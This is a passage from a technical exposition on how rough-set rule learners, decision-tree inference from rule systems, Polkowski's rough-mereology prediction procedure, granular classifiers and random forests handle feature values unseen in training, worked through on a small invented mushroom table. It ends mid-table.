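A different convention would not help, because any degree we assign to the empty set is the same for "poisonous" and "edible". Counting n4 as a member of its own neighbourhood would not help either. The degree would then be 1 if n4 is poisonous and 0 if it is edible, which is what the picker wants to find out. Pawlak and Skowron define the approximations only for objects in the table, so this is not a flaw in their definitions, but new objects need a separate method.

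### From full rows to patterns

Pawlak and Skowron treat the table as a sample U from a larger universe of objects. The concept C covers the whole universe, but the learner sees only the part of it that falls in the sample. Their *inductive extension* estimates degrees of inclusion for new objects in four steps:

1. **Find general patterns.** Each object's row of values is a pattern, but a full row fits very few new objects. The learner therefore looks for shorter patterns, for example by dropping some of the values. Each mushroom row yields 15 patterns with at least one value. The learner keeps those that do well on a quality measure, such as how many recorded members and non-members of C they fit.
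2. **Estimate how far each pattern lies inside the concept.** The learner uses the recorded objects that fit the pattern. Both foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, so "foul odour" gets degree 1. "No odour" gets 0 and "wood" gets 1/2.
3. **Measure how well the new object fits each pattern.** In the simplest case, the degree is 1 if the object has all the values in the pattern, and 0 otherwise.
4. **Settle conflicts.** The learner combines the degrees from the two previous steps, usually by letting the patterns vote.

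The learner needs only the degrees of inclusion used in the vote, not the new object's neighbourhood in the larger universe. Researchers have generalized these degrees into *rough mereology*, a theory of how one object can be part of another to some degree. Polkowski's method for new objects builds on this theory.

Suppose the learner keeps two rules, "foul odour means poisonous" and "no odour means edible". Mushrooms n1 and n2 have no odour, so they are edible by the second rule. That rule doesn't use cap colour, so n2's new green cap doesn't affect the result. Mushroom n3 smells of almond, so it matches neither rule. Mushroom n4 also matches neither.

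The decision about n2 depends on the assumption that cap colour is irrelevant among odourless mushrooms. Rule C from the discussion of mistake bounds also fits all four rows, but it classifies n2 as poisonous. The short list gives an answer because the learner has already discarded C.

The second step also assumes that the recorded share is close to the share in the whole universe. Two edible mushrooms out of two is weak evidence for that, because if half of all odourless mushrooms were poisonous, two random ones would both be edible a quarter of the time.

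### Which rules the learner keeps

The two odour rules are the ones LEM2 finds. LEM2 is a rule-finding algorithm in LERS (Learning from Examples using Rough Sets), a system that Grzymala-Busse describes in the chapter *Rule Induction from Rough Approximations*. For each rule about a concept, LEM2 starts with the value shared by the most objects of that concept not yet covered by a rule, then adds values until the rule has no exceptions in the table. For "poisonous", it picks "foul", which covers both poisonous objects and needs no further condition.

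LEM1, another algorithm in LERS, first looks for a small set of features that still determines the decision. It goes through the columns in order and deletes each one that it can spare. With the mushroom columns in their usual order, it deletes cap, habitat and ring and arrives at the same two odour rules. If someone moves the odour column to the front, LEM1 deletes odour first, then habitat, and keeps cap and ring. It then produces four rules:

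- brown cap and single ring: edible
- brown cap and no ring: poisonous
- red cap: poisonous
- white cap: edible

These rules fit the table as well as the odour rules do, but they give different results for the new mushrooms. Mushroom n3 now matches the first rule and is classified as edible, while n2 matches no rule because its cap is green. Whether an unseen value prevents a decision therefore depends on which features the rules use, which here depends on the order of the columns.

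*Foundations of Rough Set Theory* (Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality measure that can be used to choose between such lists. It starts with the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one. This ratio is 1/3 for cap alone and 1 for odour alone, for cap with ring, and for all four features. The measure then combines the ratio with the length of the description, so that shorter descriptions can score higher. Odour alone is the shortest of the three descriptions with a ratio of 1. Favouring shorter descriptions resembles the preference for short programs that Ebtekar and colleagues propose.

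If the table is inconsistent, LERS induces *certain* rules from the lower approximation and *possible* rules from the upper one. The chapter's example lists ten days by wind, humidity and temperature, with a decision about whether to take a trip. Two of the days have identical weather, but the decision is "yes" for one and "maybe" for the other. One certain rule for "yes" requires low wind and low humidity, and the other requires medium humidity and medium temperature. The possible rule requires only low wind, and it gives the correct decision for four of the five recorded days it matches. A new day with low wind, high humidity and high temperature matches the possible rule but neither certain rule. Possible rules therefore match more new objects, but they have known exceptions in the table.

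When several rules match a new object, LERS adds up a score for each decision. Each matching rule contributes its *strength* (the number of training objects it classifies correctly) multiplied by its *specificity* (the number of its conditions). Suppose the learner adds "brown cap and meadow means poisonous", which o3 supports, to the odour rules. For n1, "no odour means edible" scores 2 × 1 and the new rule scores 1 × 2, so the decisions tie. If the learner instead keeps all eight of the shortest rules that have no exceptions in the same table, "brown cap and single ring means edible" also matches, and "edible" wins by 4 to 2.

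### When no rule matches

The simplest solution is to give every unmatched object the same default decision, such as the most common one in the table. Two of the four mushrooms are poisonous, so there is no majority, and a cautious picker would choose "poisonous" as the default. This method always provides an answer, but it ignores everything known about the object.

LERS instead uses *partial matching*. If no rule matches completely, it considers every rule with at least one satisfied condition and multiplies the rule's usual score by a *matching factor*, the share of its conditions that the object satisfies:

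score = (satisfied conditions / all conditions) × strength × specificity.

Since specificity is the total number of conditions in a rule, the formula reduces to the number of satisfied conditions times the rule's strength. Failed conditions therefore don't lower the score. A rule with two of its three conditions satisfied gets the same score as an equally strong rule with two of ten satisfied.

Partial matching helps with n2 under the cap-and-ring rules. n2's single ring satisfies one of the two conditions in "brown cap and single ring means edible", and no other rule has a satisfied condition, so partial matching predicts that n2 is edible. It can't help with n3 under the odour rules, because each of those rules has only one condition and so matches completely or not at all. Short rules are more likely to match completely, but they have fewer conditions that could give a partial match.

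When no rule covers a new object, a learner can also use the closest rule. *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should be Preferred over Discriminative Ones* gives an example with two classes, Europe and South America, and one rule for each. Each rule has three conditions, on size, age and CO₂, and the conditions of one rule are the opposites of the other's. Neither rule covers any of the test examples, so the learner gives each example the class of the closest rule. If closeness is the number of satisfied conditions, ties are impossible because each test example satisfies two conditions of one rule and one of the other.

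The methods can disagree even when they use the same rules. Suppose the learner treats each of the four mushroom rows as a rule with four conditions. Mushroom n3 shares three values with o1, two with o2, one with o3 and none with o4. The closest rule, o1, predicts that n3 is edible. In the partial vote, "edible" gets 3 + 0 and "poisonous" gets 2 + 1, so they tie.

| Rules and matching | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
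|---|---|---|---|---|
| odour rules, complete or partial | edible | edible | no match | no match |
| cap-and-ring rules, complete only | edible | no match | edible | no match |
| cap-and-ring rules, then partial | edible | edible | edible | no match |
| full rows, partial vote | edible | edible | tie | no match |
| full rows, closest rule | edible | edible | edible | tie |

All these methods treat an unseen value as an ordinary mismatch. If a rule requires an object to have no odour, an almond odour fails the condition just as a foul one does, although the table includes decisions for objects with a foul odour and none for objects with an almond odour. None of the methods can decide about n4, except by a default, because n4 shares no value with any rule.

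Refusal is the remaining option, and Banerjee and colleagues build it into the vote. They add up the strengths of the matching rules for and against the concept, which gives two weights, w₁ and w₀. The user sets a minimum weight ω and a minimum lead θ. The degree to which an object belongs to the concept is then

- undefined, if both weights are below ω;
- 1, if w₁ is above ω and leads by at least θ;
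- 0, if w₀ is above ω and leads by at least θ;
- (θ + w₁ − w₀) / 2θ, otherwise.

Let a rule's strength be the share of its class that it covers in the table, and set ω = 0.2 and θ = 1. The odour rules then have strength 1, and "brown cap and meadow means poisonous" has strength 0.5. For n2, the weights are 0 for "poisonous" and 1 against, so its degree is 0. For n1, they are 0.5 and 1, so its degree is 0.25. For n3 and n4, both weights are 0 and the degree is undefined.

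Banerjee and colleagues define new approximations from these degrees. The lower approximation contains the objects with degree 1, and the upper approximation contains those whose degree is above 0 or undefined. Mushrooms n3 and n4 are therefore in the boundary region instead of belonging with certainty to two opposite concepts. Mushroom n1 is also in the boundary region because the rules that apply to it conflict, while no rule applies to n3. A picker who looks only at the approximations cannot tell these two cases apart.

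ω and θ do not guarantee a limit on errors, unlike the abstention thresholds of Goldwasser and colleagues. The vote gives no decision only when no retained rule applies or the rules that apply are too weak, and a single strong rule is enough for a definite answer, as with n2. Banerjee and colleagues warn that extending rules from a sample carries a risk, and write that researchers are still far from fully understanding the discovery processes behind such strategies.

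### Finding out which rules apply

Each of these remedies begins once the learner knows that no rule applies. Finding this out can be expensive if every feature requires a laboratory test. Kerven Durdymyradov and Mikhail Moshkov study how few features one has to check. They assume that the rules are available but the table they came from is not.

*Construction of Decision Trees and Acyclic Decision Graphs from Decision Rule Systems* (Durdymyradov and Moshkov, 2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding all the rules that apply to an object, finding all the decisions those rules support, and finding at least one rule that applies. Each task has a closed version, in which features take only values that occur in the rules, and an extended version, in which they can take any value. The extended version adds the symbol ∗ to each feature's possible values to represent every value the rules do not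 mention. For the odour rules, almond, aniseed and garlic are all ∗. Which values count as ∗ depends on the rules, not on the table, so a brown cap is also ∗ if the rules mention only red caps.

The extra symbol can make the task harder. Suppose the picker has the two odour rules and the rule "red cap means poisonous", and needs at least one that applies. In the closed version, asking about the odour is enough, because it must be foul or absent and either answer triggers a rule. In the extended version, the odour may also be almond, which triggers neither odour rule, so the picker then has to ask about the cap as well.

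A decision tree represents such a sequence of questions. Each branching point names a feature and has one branch for each value in the rules and one for ∗, whereas trees trained on data need other ways to handle unseen values. Each end point lists the rules that apply. The *depth* of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path through it. For n3, a tree for the two odour rules has a single question, about odour, and the ∗ branch leads to an empty list. This list is a complete solution to the tree's task, but it gives no decision about n3, so the picker still has to choose between a default, a partial match and a refusal.

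Let h be the smallest possible depth of a tree that finds all applicable rules in the extended version. Durdymyradov and Moshkov (2024), in *Greedy Algorithm for Inference of Decision Trees from Decision Rule Systems*, give three lower bounds on h:

- **The smallest cover, β.** This is the smallest number of features such that every rule with any conditions mentions at least one of them. If every answer is ∗, as it would be for n4, the tree can exclude a rule only by asking about a feature in it.
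- **The length of the longest rule, d.** To confirm that a rule applies, the tree has to check all its conditions.
- **ln M / ln(k + 1).** Here M is the number of longest rules with different conditions, and k is the largest number of values that the rules mention for any feature. For each of these M rules, some object satisfies it and has ∗ everywhere else, so the tree needs at least M different end points. A tree of depth h has at most (k + 1)^h. With 1,000 such rules and nine values per feature, h is at least 3.

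Durdymyradov and Moshkov (2023) prove in *Bounds on Depth of Decision Trees Derived from Decision Rule Systems* that the smallest depth of a decision tree can be far below the number of features. Suppose there are 100 forests, each with its own chemical test, and 100 rules of the form "if the mushroom comes from forest i and test i is positive, it is poisonous". The rules mention 101 features, but the tree needs only two questions, first which forest the mushroom comes from and then whether that forest's test is positive. If the mushroom comes from an unlisted forest, the first question is enough to establish that no rule applies.

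Writing out a whole tree may be impractical, because in many cases its size grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the rule system. The 2024 algorithm therefore works out only the path for the object at hand, in rounds:

1. Take the longest remaining rules. Choose the feature that occurs in the most of them, then the feature that occurs in the most of those not yet covered, and so on until every one is covered.
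2. Ask for the values of the chosen features.
3. Discard the rules that the answers contradict, and remove the satisfied conditions from the others. Stop if no conditions remain, and otherwise start another round.

Every round shortens the longest remaining rule, so there are at most d rounds and therefore at most h. Each round asks at most h² ln(k + 1) + 1 questions. The total depth is thus at most

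h³ ln(k + 1) + h.

In the example with 100 forests, h is 2 and k is 100, so the bound allows 38 questions. The algorithm needs only two because it starts with the forest, which occurs in every rule. An earlier algorithm has a better bound of h³, or 8 questions here. It covers the rules by taking all the features of one uncovered rule at a time, so it starts with the forest and one particular test and may need a third question.

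The bounds turn out to be a poor guide to performance. Durdymyradov and Moshkov, in *Experimental Study of Algorithms for Transforming Decision Rule Systems into Decision Trees* (2025), compared both algorithms with a simpler one that has no proven bound. The simpler algorithm asks about the feature that occurs in the most remaining rules, updates the rules after each answer and repeats. The researchers derived rule systems from public data sets and, for the larger ones, measured the average number of questions on 1,000 random inputs:

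| Rule system | Rules | Features | Earlier algorithm | 2024 algorithm | Simpler algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 19 | 17.01 | 15.54 | 16.01 |
| Soybean | 303 | 32 | 29.79 | 25.47 | 24.47 |
| Chess endgame | 3,133 | 35 | 34.33 | 34.62 | 33.73 |
| Gene sequences | 3,005 | 60 | 55.12 | 47.12 | 46.33 |

The simpler algorithm queried the fewest features on three of the four systems, while the earlier algorithm, which has the best bound, queried the most on three. The savings over querying every feature are modest. No rule in the Mushroom system has more than two conditions, yet all three algorithms needed about 16 or 17 of the 19 features on average because they had to confirm or exclude every rule.

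To compare the algorithms with the true minimum, the researchers drew small systems of ten rules each. In the 100 systems drawn from tic-tac-toe rules, the smallest possible depth averaged 8.09, compared with 8.12 for the simpler algorithm, 8.17 for the 2024 algorithm and 8.58 for the earlier one. These depths are numbers of questions and do not measure how often the rules are right. A new book by the two researchers and Azimkhon Ostonov, which KAUST (2026) announced in April, also covers weighted depth.

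## Polkowski's method: similarity and VC dimension

Polkowski's 2024 procedure for open-world decision systems compares a new object directly with the training objects, rather than with rules as partial matching does. It predicts a number, so it can use the whole toxicity scale. The procedure is based on reasoning by analogy, with the assumption that the more values a training object shares with the new one, the better it predicts the decision. Polkowski concedes that this assumption may be unsound.

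### Parts to a degree

Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes that the logician Stanisław Leśniewski published in 1916. In it, one thing either is or is not a part of another. Nothing is a part of itself, and if x is a part of y and y is a part of z, then x is a part of z. *Rough mereology*, which Polkowski developed, adds degrees. Every thing has a weight m above 0 and at most 1, the whole universe has weight 1, and the weights of things that don't overlap add up. If x·y is the overlap of x and y, then x is a part of y to degree

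m(x·y) / m(x).

In the 2024 procedure, the things are sets of feature values and a set's weight is the number of values in it, so X is a part of Y to degree |X ∩ Y| / |X|. Pawlak and Skowron use the same measure of inclusion for neighbourhoods and concepts. For example, {green, wood} is a part of {none, wood, single} to degree 1/2. The degree can change when X and Y are swapped. The set {none, wood, single} is a part of the set of n2's four values to degree 1, but the set of n2's values is a part of {none, wood, single} only to degree 3/4.

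Polkowski derives the theory from Aristotle's logic, where a is a proper part of b if all a are b and some b are not a. The prediction procedure needs only the ratio.

### The procedure

1. Collect the values of the new object in a set A.
2. For each training object o, form the *touching set* T(o), which contains the values in A that o shares.
3. Choose a number ε from 0 to 1. For each o, find the *ε-components* of T(o), the subsets of A that are parts of T(o) to degree ε.
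4. Find the VC dimension of this collection of subsets. Call it VC(o), and call the largest one VC*.
5. Choose a positive whole number δ. Give each o a tolerance radius of δ · VC(o) / VC*, rounded down. The prediction d̂(o) may be any decision within this radius of o's own decision.
6. Ask an expert for the correct decision. Each training object whose tolerance range contains it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

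The procedure succeeds on a set of new objects if at least one training object earns a reward for each of them. Polkowski also suggests a single weighted prediction,

d̂ = Σ d̂(o) · VC(o) / Σ VC(o),

where both sums run over all training objects. (Polkowski divides every VC(o) by VC*, which cancels out.) Unlike the rewards, this number is available before the expert answers.

Each value in A must be labelled with its feature. Otherwise, an object with 40 yes-or-no features would have a set A with at most two members, "yes" and "no". Polkowski states the procedure for consistent tables and makes an inconsistent table consistent by treating the decision as one more feature. Two rows that differ only in their decisions then contribute two different predictions.

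### A prediction for n2

Mushroom n2 has a green cap and no odour, grows in a wood and has a single ring. With ε = 1, the ε-components of a touching set are its subsets, which can pick out any selection of its members. The VC dimension is therefore the number of shared values. Take δ = 3:

| Object | Toxicity | Touching set | VC dimension | Radius | Tolerance range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | none, wood, single | 3 | 3 | 0 to 4 |
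| o2 | 9 | wood, single | 2 | 2 | 7 to 10 |
| o3 | 8 | empty | 0 | 0 | 8 only |
| o4 | 2 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

If each training object predicts its own toxicity, the weighted prediction is

(3 × 1 + 2 × 9 + 0 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (3 + 2 + 0 + 1) = 23/6 ≈ 3.8,

so n2 is edible. But step 5 allows any prediction within the tolerance range. If the objects all predict the lowest score in their ranges, the result is 2.5, and if they all predict the highest, it is 5.8, which would make n2 poisonous. The verdict therefore depends on a choice that the procedure leaves open. The calculations below always use each object's own score.

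The four objects share 3, 1, 2 and 2 values with n1, which gives a prediction of 4. They share 3, 2, 1 and 0 values with n3, which gives 4.8. The method classifies both mushrooms as edible, though n3 only narrowly.

Mushroom n4 shares no values with any row, so all four touching sets are empty and every VC dimension is 0. The radius in step 5 is then δ · 0/0, which is undefined, and so is the weighted prediction. Polkowski adds that a training object with an empty touching set predicts its own decision. This gives the scores 1, 9, 8 and 2 for n4, but no weights for combining them. The procedure, which was designed for objects with new values, therefore gives no answer when all the values are new.

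### The choice of ε

With ε = 1/2, a component must have as many values inside the touching set as outside it. For o1, the only value outside is green, so the components are {green, none}, {green, wood} and {green, single}. Shattering two values takes four different subsets, so the VC dimension is only 1. For o2, two values lie inside and two outside. The components are the four pairs that take one value from each side, together with the full set A. They shatter {wood, green}, so the dimension is 2. Object o4 has a dimension of 1 and o3 has 0. The weighted prediction becomes

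(1 × 1 + 2 × 9 + 0 × 8 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 2 + 0 + 1) = 21/4 = 5.25,

and n2 is now poisonous, although neither the table nor the mushroom has changed.

At ε = 1/2, a set that is half inside the touching set is also half outside it, so exchanging the matching values for the non-matching ones leaves the components the same. An object that shares three of four values therefore gets the same weight as one that shares only one. The other settings also produce odd results:

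| ε | VC dimensions of o1 to o4 | Prediction for n2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 5.7 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5.5 |
| 1/2 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 5.25 |
| 2/3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 3.8 |
| any other value | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

With four features, the share of a set that lies in another can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1, so at ε = 0.6, for instance, no set qualifies as a component. At ε = 1/4 and ε = 3/4, only the full set A qualifies, and a single set cannot shatter anything. Polkowski points out that ε = 0 favours small touching sets, and o3, which has nothing in common with n2, does get the largest weight at that value.

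Polkowski's formulas for the first and fifth rows also rely on opposite conventions about the empty set. Shattering requires a component that contains none of the chosen values. At ε = 1 this component has to be the empty set, so the empty set must count as fully included in every touching set, as it does for Pawlak and Skowron. At ε = 0 the empty set must instead count as not included at all.

Polkowski argues that a suitable ε between 0 and 1 favours larger touching sets, provided that more than half of the values match. The argument takes the size limit for a component to be the larger of |T| / ε and |A \ T| / (1 − ε), where A \ T contains the values that don't match. But a component must satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. For o1 at ε = 1/2, the limits are 6 and 2, and its components have only two values. None of the intermediate settings in the table gives o1 a larger weight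 than o2.

A variant that Polkowski mentions in passing solves this problem. It admits every subset that is a part of the touching set to degree ε *or more*. Enlarging a touching set can then only add components, so a better match never gets a lower VC dimension. With "at least 1/2", the dimensions for n2 are again 3, 2, 0 and 1, and the prediction returns to 23/6. Polkowski says the variant may be important "in the discrete case", which includes every table with finitely many features. The variant doesn't help with n4, whose empty touching sets still have only the empty set as a component.

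Polkowski believes this is the first use of VC dimension for assigning decisions in rough set theory. In learning theory, VC dimension is a property of a family of rules, but Polkowski applies it to a collection of sets of feature values. For a given ε, it then depends only on how many values match and how many don't. The method uses it to turn a count of matches into a weight, so the VC bound provides no guarantee for the resulting prediction.

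### Tolerance, rewards and mistakes

A training object that matches better gets a wider tolerance range. For n2, o1 earns its reward if the expert gives any score from 0 to 4, whereas o3 has to be exactly right. Polkowski deliberately sets a stricter condition for worse predictors. A count of rewards is therefore weak evidence of which objects predict accurately, since o1 can be three points off and still earn a reward.

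If several objects earn a reward, Polkowski selects the one whose prediction is closest to the expert's score. This can't serve as a forecast, because it uses the expert's score. Polkowski also defines regret for a single new object as the error of the overall prediction minus the error of the training object that predicts it best. Even the object selected in hindsight can have regret, because only objects that earn a reward are eligible. If the expert gives n2 a 7, only o2 earns a reward. It is off by two points, but o3 is off by one, so the regret is 1. The weighted prediction can have much larger regret. If the expert gives n2 a 9, the weighted prediction is off by 5.2 points and o2 is exactly right, so the regret is 5.2.

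Polkowski counts a mistake whenever the expert's decision falls outside a training object's tolerance range, and claims there are at most |O| − 1 mistakes, where |O| is the number of training objects. The proof assumes that the ranges together cover the whole decision scale, so at least one must contain the expert's decision, but the procedure doesn't ensure this. With ε = 1 and δ = 3, the ranges for n2 leave a gap between 4 and 7. If the expert gives n2 a 6, all four training objects count as mistakes, one more than the claimed maximum.

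A larger δ closes the gap. With δ = 5, the range of o1 extends from 0 to 6 and that of o2 from 6 to 10. But then some object earns a reward whatever the expert decides, so the assumption behind the mistake bound also makes the procedure count as successful on n2 without any test.

Even where it holds, the bound applies to each new object separately, so over 1,000 new mushrooms it allows up to 3,000 mistakes by the four training objects. The bound for the Halving Algorithm instead limits the learner's own wrong predictions over a whole sequence.

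Polkowski suggests the Halving Algorithm as a fallback in case similarity predicts decisions poorly. Each training object would then always predict its own decision, alongside "a real expert" who is always right. With this expert as a fifth voter, the learner makes at most two mistakes, but it may end up copying the expert. Without the expert, this limit would require one of the four recorded scores to be correct for every new mushroom.

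The paper also sketches a repeated vote, in which a supervisor tells each training object only whether its prediction is right. Objects that are wrong drop out, and the others get smaller radii and choose new predictions, until none remain. The last group to drop out locates the correct decision. The procedure searches for a score that the supervisor already knows, and it can fail in the first round if that score lies in a gap.

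### Leaving out one mushroom at a time

Polkowski reports no experiment with the procedure, and proposes testing it by removing one training object at a time and treating it as new. On the mushroom table, with ε = 1 and δ = 3, this gives:

| Left out | True toxicity | Weighted prediction | Object that earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | 7.0 | o4 |
| o2 | 9 | 3.3 | o3 |
| o3 | 8 | 3.5 | o2 |
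| o4 | 2 | 5.7 | o1 |

The weighted prediction puts all four mushrooms in the wrong class. The procedure still succeeds on all four by Polkowski's criterion, because each time one object's range contains the true score, although that object is never the closest match.

The predictions fail because habitat and ring give the same information in this table, since every woodland mushroom has a single ring and every meadow mushroom has none. Counting it twice pairs o1 with o2 and o3 with o4, and each pair has one edible mushroom and one poisonous one. Judging by odour alone would get all four right. Four invented rows can't show how often this happens in practice, but they show that a method can meet the success criterion and still get every prediction wrong.

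### Experiments with granular classifiers

The evidence for Polkowski's general approach comes from earlier classifiers that group similar objects into *granules*. The granule of radius r around an object contains all training objects that match it on at least a fraction r of the features. When Polkowski and Artiemjew presented results on real data in *On Knowledge Granulation and Applications to Classifier Induction* (2009), they restricted themselves to "a closed world of a given decision system" and left aside how that system relates to all the objects that could exist.

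The simplest version assigns a new object the most common decision in the granule around it, breaking ties at random. For n2, the granule contains only o1 at a radius of 3/4, so the predicted decision is edible. A radius of 1/2 adds o2, which produces a tie. A radius of 1/4 also adds o4, and the prediction is edible by two to one. At a radius of 1, the granule is empty, so there is no decision. For n4, the granule is empty at every radius above 0.

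Two figures therefore matter. *Coverage* is the share of test objects that get a decision. *Accuracy*, as Polkowski and Artiemjew, in *Rough Sets In Data Analysis*, define it, is the share of those objects whose decision is correct. Artiemjew (2011), in *Stability of Optimal Parameters for Classifier Based on Simple Granules of Knowledge*, measured both by leaving out one object at a time:

| Data set | Best radius | Accuracy | Coverage | Average granule |
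|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.60 | 86.0% | 97.5% | 27 objects |
| Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer | 0.26 | 87.1% | 92.4% | 34 objects |

The classifier classified 579 of the 690 credit applicants correctly and 94 incorrectly, and made no decision on the other 17. The "best" radius is the one with the highest accuracy among those with at least 90% coverage. Artiemjew chose it using the same data, so the accuracies may be slightly too high.

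Coverage falls quickly as the radius grows. In a run with 1% of the credit values deleted, it was 97% at a radius of 0.6, 70% at 0.67, 30% at 0.73 and 7% at 0.8. At a radius of 1 it was zero, because no applicant matched another on all 15 features. Accuracy stayed near 84% over most of this range, so requiring closer matches led to many more refusals but barely lowered the error rate among the answers.

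Artiemjew also deleted larger shares of the values at random. In one set of runs, a deleted value matched only other deleted values, much as a green cap matches no recorded cap color. Objects then had less in common, so once 4% of the credit values were deleted, a radius of 0.6 no longer reached 90% coverage. With 10% deleted, the best radius was 0.47 and accuracy was 83.4%. In the other runs, a deleted value matched every value. Coverage rose to 100%, but accuracy fell to 82.8% with 10% of the values deleted and to 79.4% with 30%. A radius tuned on complete data can thus be too strict for objects with many unfamiliar values, and treating those values as matches causes errors on objects the method would otherwise have declined to classify.

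*Machine Learning via rough mereology* (Polkowski, 2024) describes a more elaborate version that uses granules to shrink the table. The learner selects granules that together cover all training objects, none of them redundant. It replaces each granule with a single row, usually by majority vote on every column including the decision, and applies an ordinary classifier to the shorter table. It repeats this for other radii and reports the best result.

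With a radius of 1/2, the four mushrooms form two granules, {o1, o2} and {o3, o4}. The new rows would be "wood, single ring" and "meadow, no ring", with ties for cap, odour and class. The shorter table has lost the only feature that by itself separates poisonous from edible mushrooms. With a radius of 3/4, every mushroom is its own granule and the table doesn't shrink.

Real tables have fared better. Polkowski and Artiemjew (2015), in *Granular Computing in Decision Approximation*, tested such classifiers on 14 public data sets, mainly with nearest-neighbour and Bayesian methods, and found that they kept their accuracy while the tables became much smaller. On the Australian Credit data, another version of the 690 credit applications, Polkowski compares the best granular result with the best of its rivals:

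| Method | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Granular classifier | 88.0% | 100% |
| Nguyen's tolerance templates | 87.5% | 100% |
| Cal5, the best method not based on rough sets | 86.9% | not given |
| Nguyen's simple templates | 92.9% | 62.3% |

The lead over the tolerance templates is three or four applicants. With 690 test objects, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the first three methods are practically equal in accuracy. The simple templates are more accurate on the applicants they classify, but they classify only about 58% of all applicants correctly.

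These experiments support the idea that similar rows tend to have similar decisions, at least in credit and medical data. They do not test touching sets, ε-components or tolerance ranges. The held-out rows come from the same tables as the training rows, so the results cover only new objects from an unchanged source. Leave-one-out tests of the 2024 procedure would have the same limitation.

### Comparison with nearest neighbours

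The nearest-neighbour method finds the k training objects closest to the new one and averages their decisions or takes a vote. Szkoła and Artiemjew observe in *Application of Sequential Neural Networks to Predict the Approximation Degree* that it shares with granular methods the assumption that similar objects have similar decisions. If closeness is the number of matching values, Polkowski's weighted prediction with ε = 1 is a nearest-neighbour average over the whole table, with each object weighted by its number of matches.

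The nearest neighbour of n2 is o1, which gives a predicted toxicity of 1. The two nearest are o1 and o2, whose plain average is 5, just enough to classify n2 as poisonous. Weighting these two by their matches gives 4.2, and adding o4 to the weighted average gives Polkowski's 3.8.

Using the whole table makes a bigger difference when the table is long. Suppose 10 recorded mushrooms share three values with a new one and have a toxicity of 1, while 990 share a single value and have a toxicity of 9. The weighted prediction is (10 × 3 × 1 + 990 × 1 × 9) / (30 + 990), or about 8.8. The ten nearest neighbours alone would give 1. Although the procedure rests on the idea that closer objects predict better, many poor matches can outweigh a few good ones. Keeping only the k best matches would prevent this but require choosing k.

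Neither method distinguishes important features from unimportant ones. In the leave-one-out test above, the single nearest neighbour is also wrong about all four mushrooms. Polkowski's *Machine Learning via rough mereology*, published four months after the open-world procedure, contains a possible remedy but neither tests it nor applies it to that procedure. The paper defines the similarity of two objects as exp(−s²), where s is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. If odour has a weight of 1 and the other three features 0.2 each, the most similar mushroom has the right class in all four cases. But these weights were chosen knowing that odour matters, and a learner would have to get them from the data or an expert.

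With equal weights and ε = 1, an unseen value has the same effect as deleting its column, because it can't belong to any touching set. Deleting the cap column leaves the prediction for n2 at 23/6. For n3 the deleted column is odour, so its score of 4.8 depends only on cap, habitat and ring. But under the weighted similarity, the almond odour lowers n3's similarity to every recorded mushroom. Its best match is o1, with a similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.96 between n2 and o1. A learner could abstain when the maximum similarity is this low.

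## Unseen feature values in trees, encodings and tabular models

With ε = 1, Polkowski's procedure ignores n3's almond odour. Decision trees, linear models and most other common programs for tabular data can't always ignore it, because they may need the odour to compute a prediction. They all handle unseen values somehow, often in a way their users didn't choose.

### Values without a side

A decision tree repeatedly splits its training objects into two groups. For a numerical feature, a split compares the value with a threshold. For a categorical feature, it sends some values to the left branch and the rest to the right. A tree trained on o1 to o4 to predict toxicity splits on odour first, since this leaves the smallest squared error. Odourless mushrooms, with a mean toxicity of 1.5, go left, and foul-smelling ones, with a mean of 8.5, go right. Almond is not assigned to either branch because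 it doesn't occur in the training data. Au (2017), in *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors*, calls this the "absent levels" problem, where a level is a value of a categorical feature.

Recorded values can cause the same problem. The foul-smelling branch contains only brown and red caps, so if the tree splits that branch by cap colour, a foul-smelling white mushroom has no branch to follow, even though the table includes a white mushroom, o4. *Random forests*, which combine the predictions of many trees, make this more common because each tree learns from a random resample of the rows. In a long table, a value that occurs in only one row is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

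To find a good split, a regression tree can order the values by their mean decision and try only the thresholds between them. With ten odours, this reduces 511 possible splits to nine. Au found that the original random forest code and early versions of randomForest, a widely used R package, gave absent values a mean of 0. Since all four toxicity scores are above 0, almond goes left, to the branch with the lower mean, and n3 gets a toxicity of 1.5. If the picker instead records safety, defined as 10 minus toxicity, the scores are still all above 0 and almond still goes to the branch with the lower mean. But that branch now holds the foul-smelling mushrooms, whose mean safety of 1.5 is a toxicity of 8.5. The same four mushrooms therefore lead to opposite predictions for n3, depending on the direction of the scale. Later versions of the package subtract the mean decision first, which changes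 where absent values go, but the choice of branch still depends on an arbitrary detail of the code.

Classification trees had similar quirks. When there were two classes and a feature had more than ten possible values, the package always sent absent values to the branch with the smaller share of the first class, so swapping the order of the classes could change the predictions. With ten or fewer values, it sent absent values to the same branch as the last value on the list.

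Other programs borrow methods designed for missing data:

| Method | Used in | Toxicity of n3 |
|---|---|---|
| stop at the split and use the mean of all objects there | rpart, gbm | 5 |
| follow the branch with more training objects | partykit (optional) | 1.5 or 8.5, as the branches tie |
| pick a branch at random, in proportion to its size | partykit (default) | 1.5 or 8.5 |
| follow both branches and average the results by branch size | C4.5 | 5 |

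The rpart package can also use a *surrogate split*, a question about another feature that divides the training objects in nearly the same way. The best surrogate for odour is cap colour, which sends three of the four mushrooms the same way as odour does. But two questions about cap colour match the odour split equally well, and they send brown caps in opposite directions, so n3's prediction depends on how the program breaks the tie.

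### How much the choice matters

Au trained 1,000 forests on each of three data sets to compare these methods, except surrogate splits. The comparison also included always going left, always going right, and *one-hot encoding*, which replaces a categorical feature with one yes-or-no column per value.

| Data set | Objects | Average share of trees with an absent value | Always left, compared with the best missing-data method |
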